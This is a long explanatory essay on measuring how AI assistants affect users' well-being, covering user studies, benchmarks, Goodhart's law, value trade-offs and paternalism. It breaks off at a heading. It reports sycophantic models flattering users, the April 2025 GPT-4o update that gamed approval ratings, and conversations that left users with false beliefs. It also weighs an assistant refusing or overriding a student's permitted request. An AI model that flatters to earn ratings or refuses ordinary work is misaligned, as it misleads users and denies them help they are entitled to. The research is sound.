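OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab made an early attempt to measure well-being in March 2025, with two linked studies of ChatGPT. In the first, researchers used automated tools to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. In the second, nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT every day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers did not assign how much people used it, so this finding is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomised. Lonely people may have talked to it more. Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial also could not show whether people would have been better off without one.

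Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (December 2026) studied people who already used Claude, the company's AI model. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Study of 2,000 Claude Users* (2026), the company surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them (28%) again in September, and matched their answers to records of their use. The study measured life satisfaction, capability, self-knowledge and relationships. Only capability changed significantly, falling from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale. Among 18- to 24-year-olds it fell by 0.27.

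How much people used Claude's chat app was almost unrelated to any of the four measures. Intentionality, meaning how deliberately people used AI and how far they felt in control of it, had a clearer link, with correlations of 0.36 for self-knowledge, 0.29 for relationships, 0.21 for capability and 0.17 for life satisfaction. The links with capability and life satisfaction weakened when Anthropic adjusted for some people's tendency to give high marks to everything, according to 虎嗅网's *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), a long account on a Chinese business site.

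The study does not show that Claude makes young people less capable or that using it deliberately makes people happier. Anthropic had no comparison group of non-users, and many young people start a course or a job in September, which can make anyone feel less able. Knowing their own minds may also lead people to use AI more deliberately, rather than the reverse. Anthropic checked whether people whose use had changed accounted for the fall in capability, and found no evidence that they did.

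The measures have weaknesses too. Anthropic wrote its own questions, and Jon-Patrick Allem, a public health researcher at Rutgers whom Faisal quotes, said it would have been "fairly easy to employ psychometrically validated measures". The Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic甩出重磅报告！用了Claude半年，有人觉得自己变傻了？* (2026) that the scales' internal consistency, or Cronbach's alpha, was between 0.60 and 0.69. Alpha is higher when answers to the questions within a scale rise and fall together, and researchers commonly look for at least 0.70.

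The most interesting problem is what "capability" means, and better statistics would not have solved it. Anthropic interviewed 535 users about their skills but did not test them. The 15% who described a skill that had got worse did not rate their overall capability significantly lower than others did. 虎嗅网 relays Anthropic's suggestion that people have begun to count what AI can do as part of what they can do. If so, a programmer who has forgotten how to write code by hand but can still deliver the software will give herself the same score as before. Whether she is still as capable depends on whether "capability" means what a person can do alone or what she can do with her usual tools. The difference matters in practice for the student, who won't have the assistant in her exam at 9.

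An experiment can give better evidence about cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI system. But the researchers found no significant effect on mood or broader psychological well-being.

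Because participants were randomly assigned to stop for a longer or shorter time, the difference in loneliness is good evidence that stopping for longer had an effect. But the experiment tested only removing AI altogether, among people who were willing to give it up for $40 a week and knew which group they were in. It does not show which conversations did the harm, or whether a different assistant would have done less. Zhao and colleagues surveyed 442 of the participants again two weeks after the experiment. The group that had stopped for longer was still less lonely, and it now also felt more competent and more autonomous, although neither of those differences had been significant when the experiment ended. A company would have found no clear benefit from giving up AI if it had measured only mood, and would have missed the gains in competence and autonomy if it had stopped measuring at the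 end of the experiment.

### Tests of models in simulated conversations

Studies of users are slow, and the product can change during them. Training an assistant on users' ratings can encourage sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. Between the spring and September of Anthropic's study, the share of conversations with Claude that contained clearly sycophantic replies fell from 8% to 1% for women and from 2.6% to 0.5% for men. By the second survey, people were answering questions about a noticeably different assistant.

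A developer who wants results before a release can test the model's behaviour instead. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, describes such a test, built by a team led from the MIT Media Lab. It has 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks. Each metric pairs a behaviour that a judge can look for in a transcript with a label that marks it as good or bad for people. Helping a student reason her way to her own solution, for example, counts as good. The team ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models, six for each model on each metric, and a language model judged the transcripts.

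The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skill development, where the figures were 45.9% and 16.3%. A majority of the human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.667, so the judge is useful, but experts would dispute a fair number of its decisions.

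The models' ranking changed with the benchmark, the age of the simulated users and the weights. Scores for avoiding harm were spread over 38.6 percentage points and scores for being helpful over only 15.9, so the weight given to each strongly affects which model ranks first. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues publish the metrics and transcripts behind the totals, so a study app's developers could ignore the overall ranking and look only at learning and health.

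ImpactBench can support a limited causal claim. If two models are given the same scenarios and one more often does a student's work for her, the likely explanation is a difference between the models. But the benchmark has no users, so it doesn't measure anyone's well-being. The inference that users learn more from a model that encourages independent reasoning depends on earlier research with real people, and on those findings still holding for new models and different students.

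For the request at 2 a.m., whoever writes the metric would have to decide in advance whether agreeing to four hours of quizzing is good or bad for the student, and every model's score would depend on that decision. The simulation also ends with the conversation, so it misses what the student does next. An assistant might get full marks for persuading a simulated student to stop at 3 a.m., even if a real student would have closed the app and opened another that would quiz her until 6.

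## Why user approval is a poor substitute for well-being

Surveys and trials are slow, so companies usually steer their products by approval, which they measure through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, how often people come back and how long they stay. These signals arrive within seconds and cost almost nothing. A thumbs-up also applies to a single reply, so a developer can train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If users' ratings feed into the score, the model gets better at earning good ratings.

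Approval is a sensible place to start, because a student who presses thumbs-down has usually received a bad answer. Time spent on an app and return visits are harder to interpret. An app that taught her a topic in 40 minutes would log less study time than one that took four hours to teach it badly, and she might return the next day because she likes the app or because she still doesn't understand the material.

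### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when governments try to use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but people now apply Goodhart's law to any target, usually in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

A small model shows how this can happen. Suppose users approve of a reply both for the help it gives (H) and for its flattery (F), so that approval is A = H + F. Flattery does some damage, so the reply's effect on well-being is W = H − cF. If H and F are independent, follow bell curves and are measured from their averages, then the expected well-being from a reply with approval a is

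E[W | A = a] = a × (σ_H² − cσ_F²) / (σ_H² + σ_F²),

where σ_H and σ_F are the standard deviations of help and flattery across replies. Let c be 0.5. If replies vary equally in help and flattery, the fraction is 0.25, and a better-rated reply is on average better for the user. Now suppose the model learns to flatter in new ways, and σ_F doubles while σ_H stays the same. The fraction becomes −0.2, so the best-rated replies are worse for users than the average reply. Users value help exactly as much as they did before. A company that had checked its ratings against well-being last year would have found a real link, and would be wrong to rely on it now.

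Choosing a better proxy doesn't remove the problem. In January 2018 Facebook began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", favouring those that friends and family would discuss over those that people would scroll past. Mark Zuckerberg presented this as a change for users' well-being and expected them to spend less time on the site. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, from internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage because angry posts drew comments.

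Approval can fail as a proxy for well-being because it never captured all of well-being, because a system learns to raise approval without helping anyone, or because the system changes the judgement people use when they rate the system. Fixing one of these problems can leave the other two in place.

### What ratings leave out

When the student rates a reply at 2:40 a.m., she knows whether the assistant was pleasant and whether the question felt useful, but not how she will feel at 9 a.m. If she is still learning the subject, she also may not know whether the explanation was correct.

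In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared an assistant's reliability with its user ratings. They tested four versions of one model: one told to put accuracy first, one told to be gently agreeable, one told to agree even against the facts, and one given no special instructions. On a benchmark of factual questions, they repeatedly pressed each version to abandon its answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without special instructions 59.6%, and the most agreeable version 8.7%. About 400 participants then each used one version, either to discuss policies such as a four-day working week or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Ratings of the most agreeable version did not differ significantly from those of the version without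 special instructions.

The participants never saw the factual questions, and there is no agreed right answer about a four-day week. Their final emails were about equally good whichever version they used. So they may have judged their own conversations well. But a developer cannot tell from a pleasant conversation about working hours that the same assistant will give up a correct answer as soon as a student doubts it.

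### The GPT-4o update

In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal in training and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

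Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, which looked good, though none of them tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went with the users' response and finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began to restore the old version.

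OpenAI's A/B test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, so the good result was weak evidence that the update benefited users. The testers' unease was better evidence because the model had not been trained to please them. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over such concerns even when the A/B results look good.

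The episode does not show how much of the harm came from the thumbs data, because OpenAI released several changes together and called its diagnosis early. But the episode fits Goodhart's law closely. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down a useful sign that something has gone wrong, and the trouble came when the company gave the ratings more influence over training.

### When the conversation changes the judge

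Advice about a quarrel can change how a person sees it, and she then rates the advice from that new point of view. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those whose actions the model endorsed rated themselves about 25% higher on how right they had been and about 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies about 9% higher in quality and were more inclined to come back for similar advice.

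The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves on the side of a dispute that Reddit users had voted was in the wrong. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "fair", which suggests they did not know they were rating flattery.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving model, which could have persuaded people to make apologies they did not owe. Nobody knows who was at fault in the 800 private quarrels. The experiments do show that the adviser's attitude moved people's view of their own conduct and their rating of the advice in the same direction, so the rating can't serve as an independent check on the advice.

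Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related effects in 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A conversation had "disempowerment potential" if it could leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really the user's own, or with actions that did not fit the user's values. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the conversations on a four-level scale, and its grades were nearly always within one level of a human's. Anthropic estimates that roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 for each. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

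To see how users rated such exchanges, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm of any kind received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. When the text showed signs that the harm had actually happened, ratings were well below average where people had acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me". Ratings were also below average where people had adopted value judgements that were not their own, but stayed above average where they had adopted false beliefs.

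The ratings are low partly because the researchers often identified those cases by the user's expressions of regret. The result about false beliefs is more informative. A man who has become convinced that his colleagues are spying on him has no reason to give a low rating to the conversation that convinced him. Still, people choose whether to leave a rating, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

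Users' ratings also don't directly determine a model's behaviour. Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people would prefer, then use its scores in training. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much, so selection by this preference model neither reproduced nor counteracted users' apparent preference for such replies.

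### The case for approval

A user often knows her own good better than anyone else. The student knows how much the exam counts, whether she slept in the afternoon and how she copes when tired, and the company may know none of this. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* that ordinary people understand their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can.

Anyone who overrules users' ratings needs another standard, and that standard will also be somebody's opinion. Cheng and colleagues used Reddit users' votes as the standard for the imagined disputes in their study. Sharma and colleagues wrote their own definitions and had an AI model apply them. They warn that an AI system also risks disempowering users if it replaces their values with its own, even if the aim is to help them.

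Some evidence also suggests that users handle flattery better than critics expect. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as dividing money between investments or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or talked to an AI model first. The model was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the model ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Where a task had a correct answer, talking to the model also made people somewhat more accurate. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had expected the model to drive people further apart.

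Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, while still picking up the facts. When the researchers instructed the model to flatter more, its advice brought people together less, and users found it less useful and less enjoyable.

This conflicts less with Cheng and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Someone working on an investment problem can learn new facts and has little pride at stake, whereas someone describing a fight with her sister has a lot to defend. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared a flattering adviser with no adviser, while Cheng and colleagues compared one with a disapproving adviser. A useful assistant can do some good even if it flatters people, but it might do more if it didn't.

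Taken with Naveed and Fain's ratings, the results suggest that people rate an assistant lower if it is blunter than today's assistants, but no higher if it flatters more. If so, seeking approval won't lead companies to keep increasing flattery, but a company that reduces it will get lower ratings. This pattern may not always hold, because users in OpenAI's test seemed to like the GPT-4o update, which flattered more than its predecessor.

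The argument from self-knowledge is a good one, but it supports deferring to the student's considered view of her life, and a thumbs-up records only whether she liked the reply. Even a desire theorist should care whether she passes the exam, which a thumbs-up doesn't measure.

### Asking later, or asking better

An obvious remedy is to ask users later whether they are satisfied. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

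Waiting until noon to ask the student helps capture what her first rating left out, because by then she knows how the exam went and how she feels. But her answer will also depend on luck, since a session that happened to cover the right topic will seem wise whatever harm it did her. She also can't know how she would have done after a night's sleep. With enough students, luck averages out, and random assignment would supply the missing comparison, but the company would have far fewer answers to work with.

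Waiting before asking users for their approval helps less when the assistant has changed their judgement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people, most of whom were randomly assigned to discuss personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI model in twelve sessions. Users of the flattering model found the conversations more helpful throughout, and felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. Yet they were less satisfied with their interactions with real people than users of the neutral model were (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others and their mood was no different. The effect is small, and satisfaction with real people was an exploratory measure. But a company that surveyed its users every week about the assistant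 alone would have seen favourable ratings and missed the lower satisfaction with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three styles before choosing one, and 54.6% chose the flattering model. Those who did were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. A company that asked only which model people wanted to keep talking to would miss that distinction, so the wording of the question matters as well as its timing.

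A more reflective rating would show the user relevant facts first. The study app could show the student that her share of correct answers stopped rising at 3:30 and then ask whether she would choose the same session again. Her answer would be close to what an informed-desire theorist would want to know. This method should correct mistakes that come from not knowing the facts, but it won't help a user who has learned to dismiss them, and the company still decides which facts to show.

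If the company then trained the assistant on these answers, Goodhart's law would apply to them too. The assistant might learn to set easier questions after 3:30, so that the student's progress looked better and she approved of the session. The company would do better to keep at least one measure out of training, such as a short quiz that students take the next day without the assistant. It could then investigate whenever ratings rise but quiz scores don't.

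## What happens when aspects of well-being compete

With better measures and more careful feedback, the study app's company could learn how a night of revision changes the student's marks, sleep and mood. It would still have to decide what to do when one of these improves and another gets worse.

Aspects of well-being can compete within a single decision, as achievement and rest do at 2 a.m. A decision can also improve one aspect now and worsen it later. Revising may calm the student tonight but leave her wretched in the morning. Resolving this kind of conflict is partly a question of fact, because it requires predicting how she will feel. In the trial that OpenAI ran with the MIT Media Lab, for example, brief use of ChatGPT's voice modes was associated with better well-being, and prolonged daily use with worse.

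One user's well-being can also compete with another's. Suppose a company locks its app at midnight. Of every 100 users, 90 gain one point of rest on a ten-point scale, and the other 10, who work late shifts, lose six points of achievement. The average user gains 0.3 points, but the shift workers get nothing in return for their loss, unlike a student who gives up sleep for an exam and gets the mark herself. An average can also hide the effects on a small group. OpenAI found that emotionally expressive conversations made up a large share of use for only a small group of heavy voice users, and warned that effects on them might not show in figures for the whole platform.

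### Scoring the student's options

Some invented scores out of ten show how the weighing works in the student's case.

| Response | Achievement | Rest | Self-direction | Mood | Total | Total with self-direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep quizzing until 6 | 7 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 22 | 30 |
| Urge sleep | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 23 | 26 |
| One more hour, by agreement | 7 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 27 | 35 |

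With equal weights, urging sleep beats quizzing until 6 by 23 to 22. If self-direction counts double, quizzing wins by 30 to 26. In general, with weights w for achievement (A), rest (R), self-direction (D) and mood (M), quizzing beats sleep when

w_A − 6w_R + 5w_D − w_M > 0.

If the other weights are 1, the answer changes when w_D exceeds 1.2. Two people who agree on all the facts about the night, and nearly agree on how much each consideration matters, could therefore give the student opposite advice.

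In the last row, the assistant suggests stopping at 3 and the student accepts. The score for achievement assumes that tiredness would cancel out whatever she learned after 3. This option matches quizzing until 6 on achievement and self-direction and does better on rest and mood. It therefore wins by 4w_R + w_M, which is above zero for any positive weights, so nobody has to decide how much sleep is worth to prefer it. It does not beat urging sleep on every aspect, because it scores lower for rest. Sleep comes out ahead if

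2w_R > w_A + 5w_D.

With the other weights at 1, rest would need a weight above 3. That would be strange for most students but reasonable for one with epilepsy, since lack of sleep can bring on seizures.

Looking for an option like the extra hour is usually a better use of effort than refining the weights. But such an option may not exist, and if the student refuses to stop at 3, the assistant faces the original conflict again.

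The scores also depend on how the assistant behaves. Urging sleep gets only 3 for self-direction on the assumption that the assistant keeps pressing her or refuses to quiz her. If it gave its reasons once and left the decision to her, self-direction might score 7, which would raise the total to 27, the same as for the extra hour. Adding the scores also treats the aspects as independent, but an hour of revision is worth less to someone too tired to remember it.

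### Equal, incomparable or on a par

Some philosophers doubt that such options can always be ranked. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses choices like the one between a career in accounting and a career in skydiving, where neither seems better overall. The careers may be incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures the value of both. They could still be comparable, since people can often rank things without measuring them. Two things are incomparable only if neither is better, they are not equally good, and they are not related in value in any other way.

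Chang uses the small-improvement argument to show that options like these are not equal. Suppose quizzing until 6 and going to bed were exactly equally good for the student. Then any improvement to going to bed, such as a ten-minute summary waiting for her at breakfast, would make it the better option. But someone torn between the two would probably still be torn after hearing about the summary. If the improved option isn't better than quizzing, the original options were not equal.

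Chang also argues that such options are comparable. The "chaining argument" for this starts with a skydiving career so dull and badly paid that accounting is plainly better. Tiny improvements, each in a single respect, then turn this career into the attractive one in the original example. According to the argument, no tiny step could make two comparable careers incomparable, so the attractive career must be comparable with accounting too. If it is also not better, worse or equal, there must be a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". *Parity and Comparability* objects that the premise about tiny steps may beg the question, because anyone who believes in incomparability will think that one of the steps does make the careers incomparable.

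A simpler reply to Chang is that "better for her" is vague. The philosopher John Broome has argued that supposedly incomparable options are only borderline cases of one being better than the other. The student's scores can illustrate this. Suppose any weight from 1 to 2 is reasonable for self-direction and nothing determines which is correct. Sleep is better if the weight is below 1.2 and quizzing is better if it is above 1.2, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that sleep is better. If the breakfast summary adds half a point to sleep's score for mood, the crossover moves only to 1.3, and the options stay unranked. Vagueness can therefore explain why a small improvement doesn't settle the ranking, without a fourth relation.

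In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, Chang describes the case for parity as an argument by elimination, so it fails if vagueness explains the examples equally well. Defenders of parity correctly reply that a person torn between two careers isn't wondering how to use the word "better". But she may well be wondering how much each consideration should count, and vague weights would leave her just as hesitant.

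The assistant doesn't need to know which account is right. On both, more facts about the night may not show that either option is better. Both also imply that treating the options as equal would be a mistake, because then adding something as minor as a breakfast summary to one option could settle whether the student should sleep. If she can reasonably choose either option, that is also a good reason to let her choose.

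### Weights, priorities and minimums

A policy that covers thousands of nights still needs some rule for combining aspects. The simplest is a weighted sum, like the one used for the student's scores, but it lets a large enough gain in one aspect make up for any loss in another. With equal weights, an option that scored 10 for achievement, self-direction and mood but 0 for rest would total 30 and beat an option that scored 7 on all four, which would total 28. That result is hard to accept if a 0 for rest means that the student collapses.

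Strict priority avoids this by ranking the aspects and using lower-ranked ones only to break ties. If rest comes first, urging sleep wins because it has the highest rest score, 8. It would still win if the extra hour scored 7.9 for rest and 10 for everything else. Strict priority is easy to state and check, and it would stop a company from sacrificing its users' safety to hold their attention. But hardly anyone gives an ordinary good like sleep strict priority, since that would mean never staying up for a friend's birthday.

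Minimum thresholds rule out any option that scores too low on some aspect. With a minimum of 4, quizzing until 6 fails on rest, urging sleep fails on self-direction, and only the extra hour passes. With a minimum of 3, urging sleep also passes, and the rule can't decide between it and the extra hour. With a minimum of 7, nothing passes. Thresholds also let tiny differences decide whether an option passes. A score of 3.9 fails and a 4 passes, though no questionnaire could reliably measure that difference.

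The most defensible rule probably combines a few low minimums, which exclude serious harm, with rough weights for trade-offs above them, though someone still has to choose both. A small change near a minimum can still reverse the decision, but most ordinary cases don't come close to one.

### How people trade aspects off

A company could take its weights from the people whose well-being is at stake. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, analysed hypothetical choices by 4,608 Americans. Each question offered two options that differed in two to six aspects of life over the next four years, such as slightly better health versus much more financial security. A computer picked the aspects at random from a long list, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each one affected people's choices.

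They assumed that a small change in a person's well-being is roughly

Δu ≈ Σⱼ mⱼ Δaⱼ,

where Δaⱼ is the change in aspect j and mⱼ is its marginal utility, meaning how much a little more of it is worth to her. When respondents chose for themselves, the overall well-being of themselves and their families had the largest weight, 0.46. This means that moving the aspect from "much higher" under one option to "much higher" under the other shifted the average answer by 46% of the response scale. Health had a weight of 0.42, freedom to choose among many options 0.32, feeling happy 0.26, a sense of achievement 0.21 and quality of sleep 0.19. Social status and power over other people came out slightly below zero. Benjamin and colleagues suspect that people were reporting the preferences they would like to have.

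If "rest" means quality of sleep, applying these weights to the student's scores gives quizzing 5.71 and sleep 5.30. If it means health, sleep gets 7.14 and quizzing 6.17. The extra hour scores highest either way, with 6.73 or 8.11. This goes far beyond what the survey supports, because its weights are averages over many people and hold only for small changes, and the respondents were thinking about four years rather than one night. Still, the choice of what "rest" means reversed the ranking of quizzing and sleep, and a company could easily make that choice without noticing.

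The weights also changed when respondents voted on policies for the whole nation. The weight on health fell from 0.42 to 0.29, while the weight on freedom to choose rose slightly to 0.35. With these weights, sleep's lead over quizzing almost disappears, even if "rest" means health (5.71 to 5.65). A company that asked users what they wanted for themselves might therefore write a different policy from one that asked what they wanted for everybody. Benjamin and colleagues built their index for individuals and left open how to combine it across people.

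*What Do People Want?* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a later survey, also measured how much of each aspect people already had. Respondents rated aspects of their lives from 0 to 100, then chose between small changes from those ratings, such as a rise from 58 to 62 in one aspect or a few points in another. Comparing aspects requires a common unit. In the researchers' example, whether people value watermelons more than grapes may depend on whether the comparison is per piece or per pound. The researchers used points on each person's own scale as the unit, which is workable but relies on people using a "point" in much the same way for health as for friendship.

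The revised results cover 126 aspects of well-being and more than half a million choices by 896 people. Family, money and health mattered most, ahead of happiness and life satisfaction. Preferences varied a great deal within demographic groups but not between them, so the student's age and occupation are a poor guide to how much she values each aspect. Preferences also varied with how much of an aspect a person already had. A student who has slept well all week can sensibly give up hours of sleep that would matter much more to her after three short nights. A policy that gives rest one fixed weight would not account for this difference.

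### What people gained by giving up AI assistants

Weights are useful only if someone knows how each option affects each aspect of well-being. Zhao and colleagues' experiment, in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, provides some of this information. The two-week group became slightly less lonely, saw more people in person and gained social support (by 0.10 standard deviations), although 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than company. Loneliness fell more among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but daily time spent on it made no difference.

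None of the main outcomes got significantly worse. Time spent working barely changed. When the two-week group described how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% of the comments mentioned improvements, 42.3% little or no change, and 8.8% worse or mixed interactions.

However, Zhao and colleagues measured how long people worked, not how much they got done or how well they did it. Most participants used AI to be productive, so the experiment did not measure the most likely downside of giving it up. It could also have missed modest effects on the outcomes it did measure. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the team planned for differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times the size of the fall in loneliness.

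The experiment is good evidence that a two-week break helped these people's social lives. To conclude that it improved their well-being overall, we would need to know how it affected their work and how much that mattered to them. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that took the longer break reported using AI less than the others, which may mean some of them thought the trade-off was worthwhile. But among those who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant.

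### The argument for overriding the student's choice

Participants in that experiment agreed to give up AI and received money for it. Stopping the student's session against her wishes would be paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice for her own good. An argument for doing so needs several premises:

1. Quizzing until 6 would be worse for the student than going to bed.
2. She wants it because she is making a mistake, and not because she values the exam more than her critics do.
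3. The assistant can tell that she is making a mistake.
4. Refusing would leave her better off, even counting her loss of self-direction.
5. If all this is true, the assistant may override an adult's choice about her own night.

Therefore, the assistant may refuse to quiz her.

The illustrative scores only weakly support the claim that quizzing is worse for her. Sleep leads by one point out of 23 with equal weights, and it falls behind if self-direction gets slightly more weight. The claim would be much stronger if she had already been awake for two nights.

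It is also hard to show that she is making a mistake. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, asked 2,699 people about hypothetical choices. In one scenario, a student can stay up another hour with friends or go to bed and be more alert in class. Across all the scenarios, 83% of the time people said they would choose the option they expected to make them happier or more satisfied. They did so least often in scenarios modelled on what students considered important life decisions.

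At least some of the people whose choices didn't match their predictions seem to have wanted something besides their own happiness, since they knew which option they expected to be happier with and still preferred the other. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, family happiness and social status all helped to explain their choices. A paternalist might instead take the mismatches as evidence that people choose badly. The survey can't show whether people predicted their happiness correctly. The student may also be wrong about how well she will think at 9 a.m., and if so, the assistant can tell her.

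John Stuart Mill gave a similar answer in *On Liberty*. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. Once he knows of the danger, Mill thought, the decision should normally be his. The assistant has time to warn the student, so by Mill's reasoning it should do that and normally leave the decision to the student.

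The assistant would have to rely on what she tells it to recognise a mistake, because the 2025 survey suggests that it could not safely guess her priorities from her age or occupation.

Refusing to quiz her also doesn't ensure that she sleeps, because she might open another app or lie awake worrying. If refusing left her with scores of 5 for achievement, 2 for rest, 3 for self-direction and 4 for mood, her total would be 14, far below any option in the table. A paternalist has to compare quizzing her with what she would actually do after a refusal.

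The principle that one may sometimes override an adult for her own good is easier to defend. Many people accept seat-belt laws, which inconvenience drivers only slightly and prevent severe injuries. A sleepless night is much less serious than a car crash, and most people recover from it. The principle therefore supports refusing a user who describes chest pains after a third night on stimulants more strongly than it supports refusing this student.

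If the assistant refuses to help a student only because it thinks she should be asleep, it puts its judgement about her good in place of hers, although less forcefully than if it locked her out of the app. A defender of refusal could reply that declining to help is not interference, since the student can still use paper flashcards. A human tutor who goes home at midnight isn't being paternalistic, but she has a reason of her own to stop, whereas the assistant does not get tired.

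The argument for refusing her is therefore weak. The assistant could get much of the benefit of refusing by telling her what it knows about sleep and suggesting that they stop at 3 a.m., while leaving the decision to her. It could also let her set a limit in the afternoon, when she is calmer, and remind her of it at 2 a.m. This would partly address the paternalist's concern about tired judgement, through a rule she chose herself.

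In their work on well-being indices, Benjamin and colleagues prefer to weight aspects of well-being by people's stated choices rather than let experts set the weights paternalistically. They concede that stated choices can be biased, for instance when one answer looks more respectable than another.

### How AI models rank conflicting values

AI models already make these trade-offs, whether or not anyone has told them how to weigh the values. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) introduced ConflictScope, an automated method for studying how they do so. A researcher supplies a list of values, and ConflictScope generates scenarios in which two of them conflict. A language model then plays a user in each scenario and writes a message, and the model under test gives an open-ended reply. The researchers infer from many such replies which values the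 model tends to favour.

Models gave more support to protective values, such as avoiding harm, when they answered multiple-choice questions, but shifted towards personal values, such as the user's autonomy, when they wrote open-ended replies. A model might therefore choose "encourage the student to sleep" from a list, but quiz a student until 6 a.m. when she asks for help at 2. A company that wants to know how its assistant will respond to users should test it with realistic requests.

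Liu and colleagues also put a detailed ordering of values in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation begins. This improved the models' agreement with the intended ranking by 14%, which the researchers call moderate success. A company could use the same method to tell its assistant that self-direction comes before rest. Taken literally, however, that ordering would favour the student's request even if she had not slept for three days, so the company would also need to say how much lost rest should reverse it.

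Even an accurate ranking may not predict what a model does. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings*, a post on the Alignment Forum, ranked models' values using 43,960 questions that other researchers had written to test model specifications. The rankings only sometimes predicted the models' behaviour in new situations. One reason may be that models, like people, value rest more in some situations than in others, and a single ranking leaves out how much of each good is at stake.

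## How AI systems read a well-being principle

The company behind the study app would probably license an AI model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and add its policy as an instruction. The developer would already have trained the model to follow a model specification, a long document describing how it should behave. These specifications include guidance about what is good for users, which affects how the model interprets the app's one-line policy.

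### What the developers ask for

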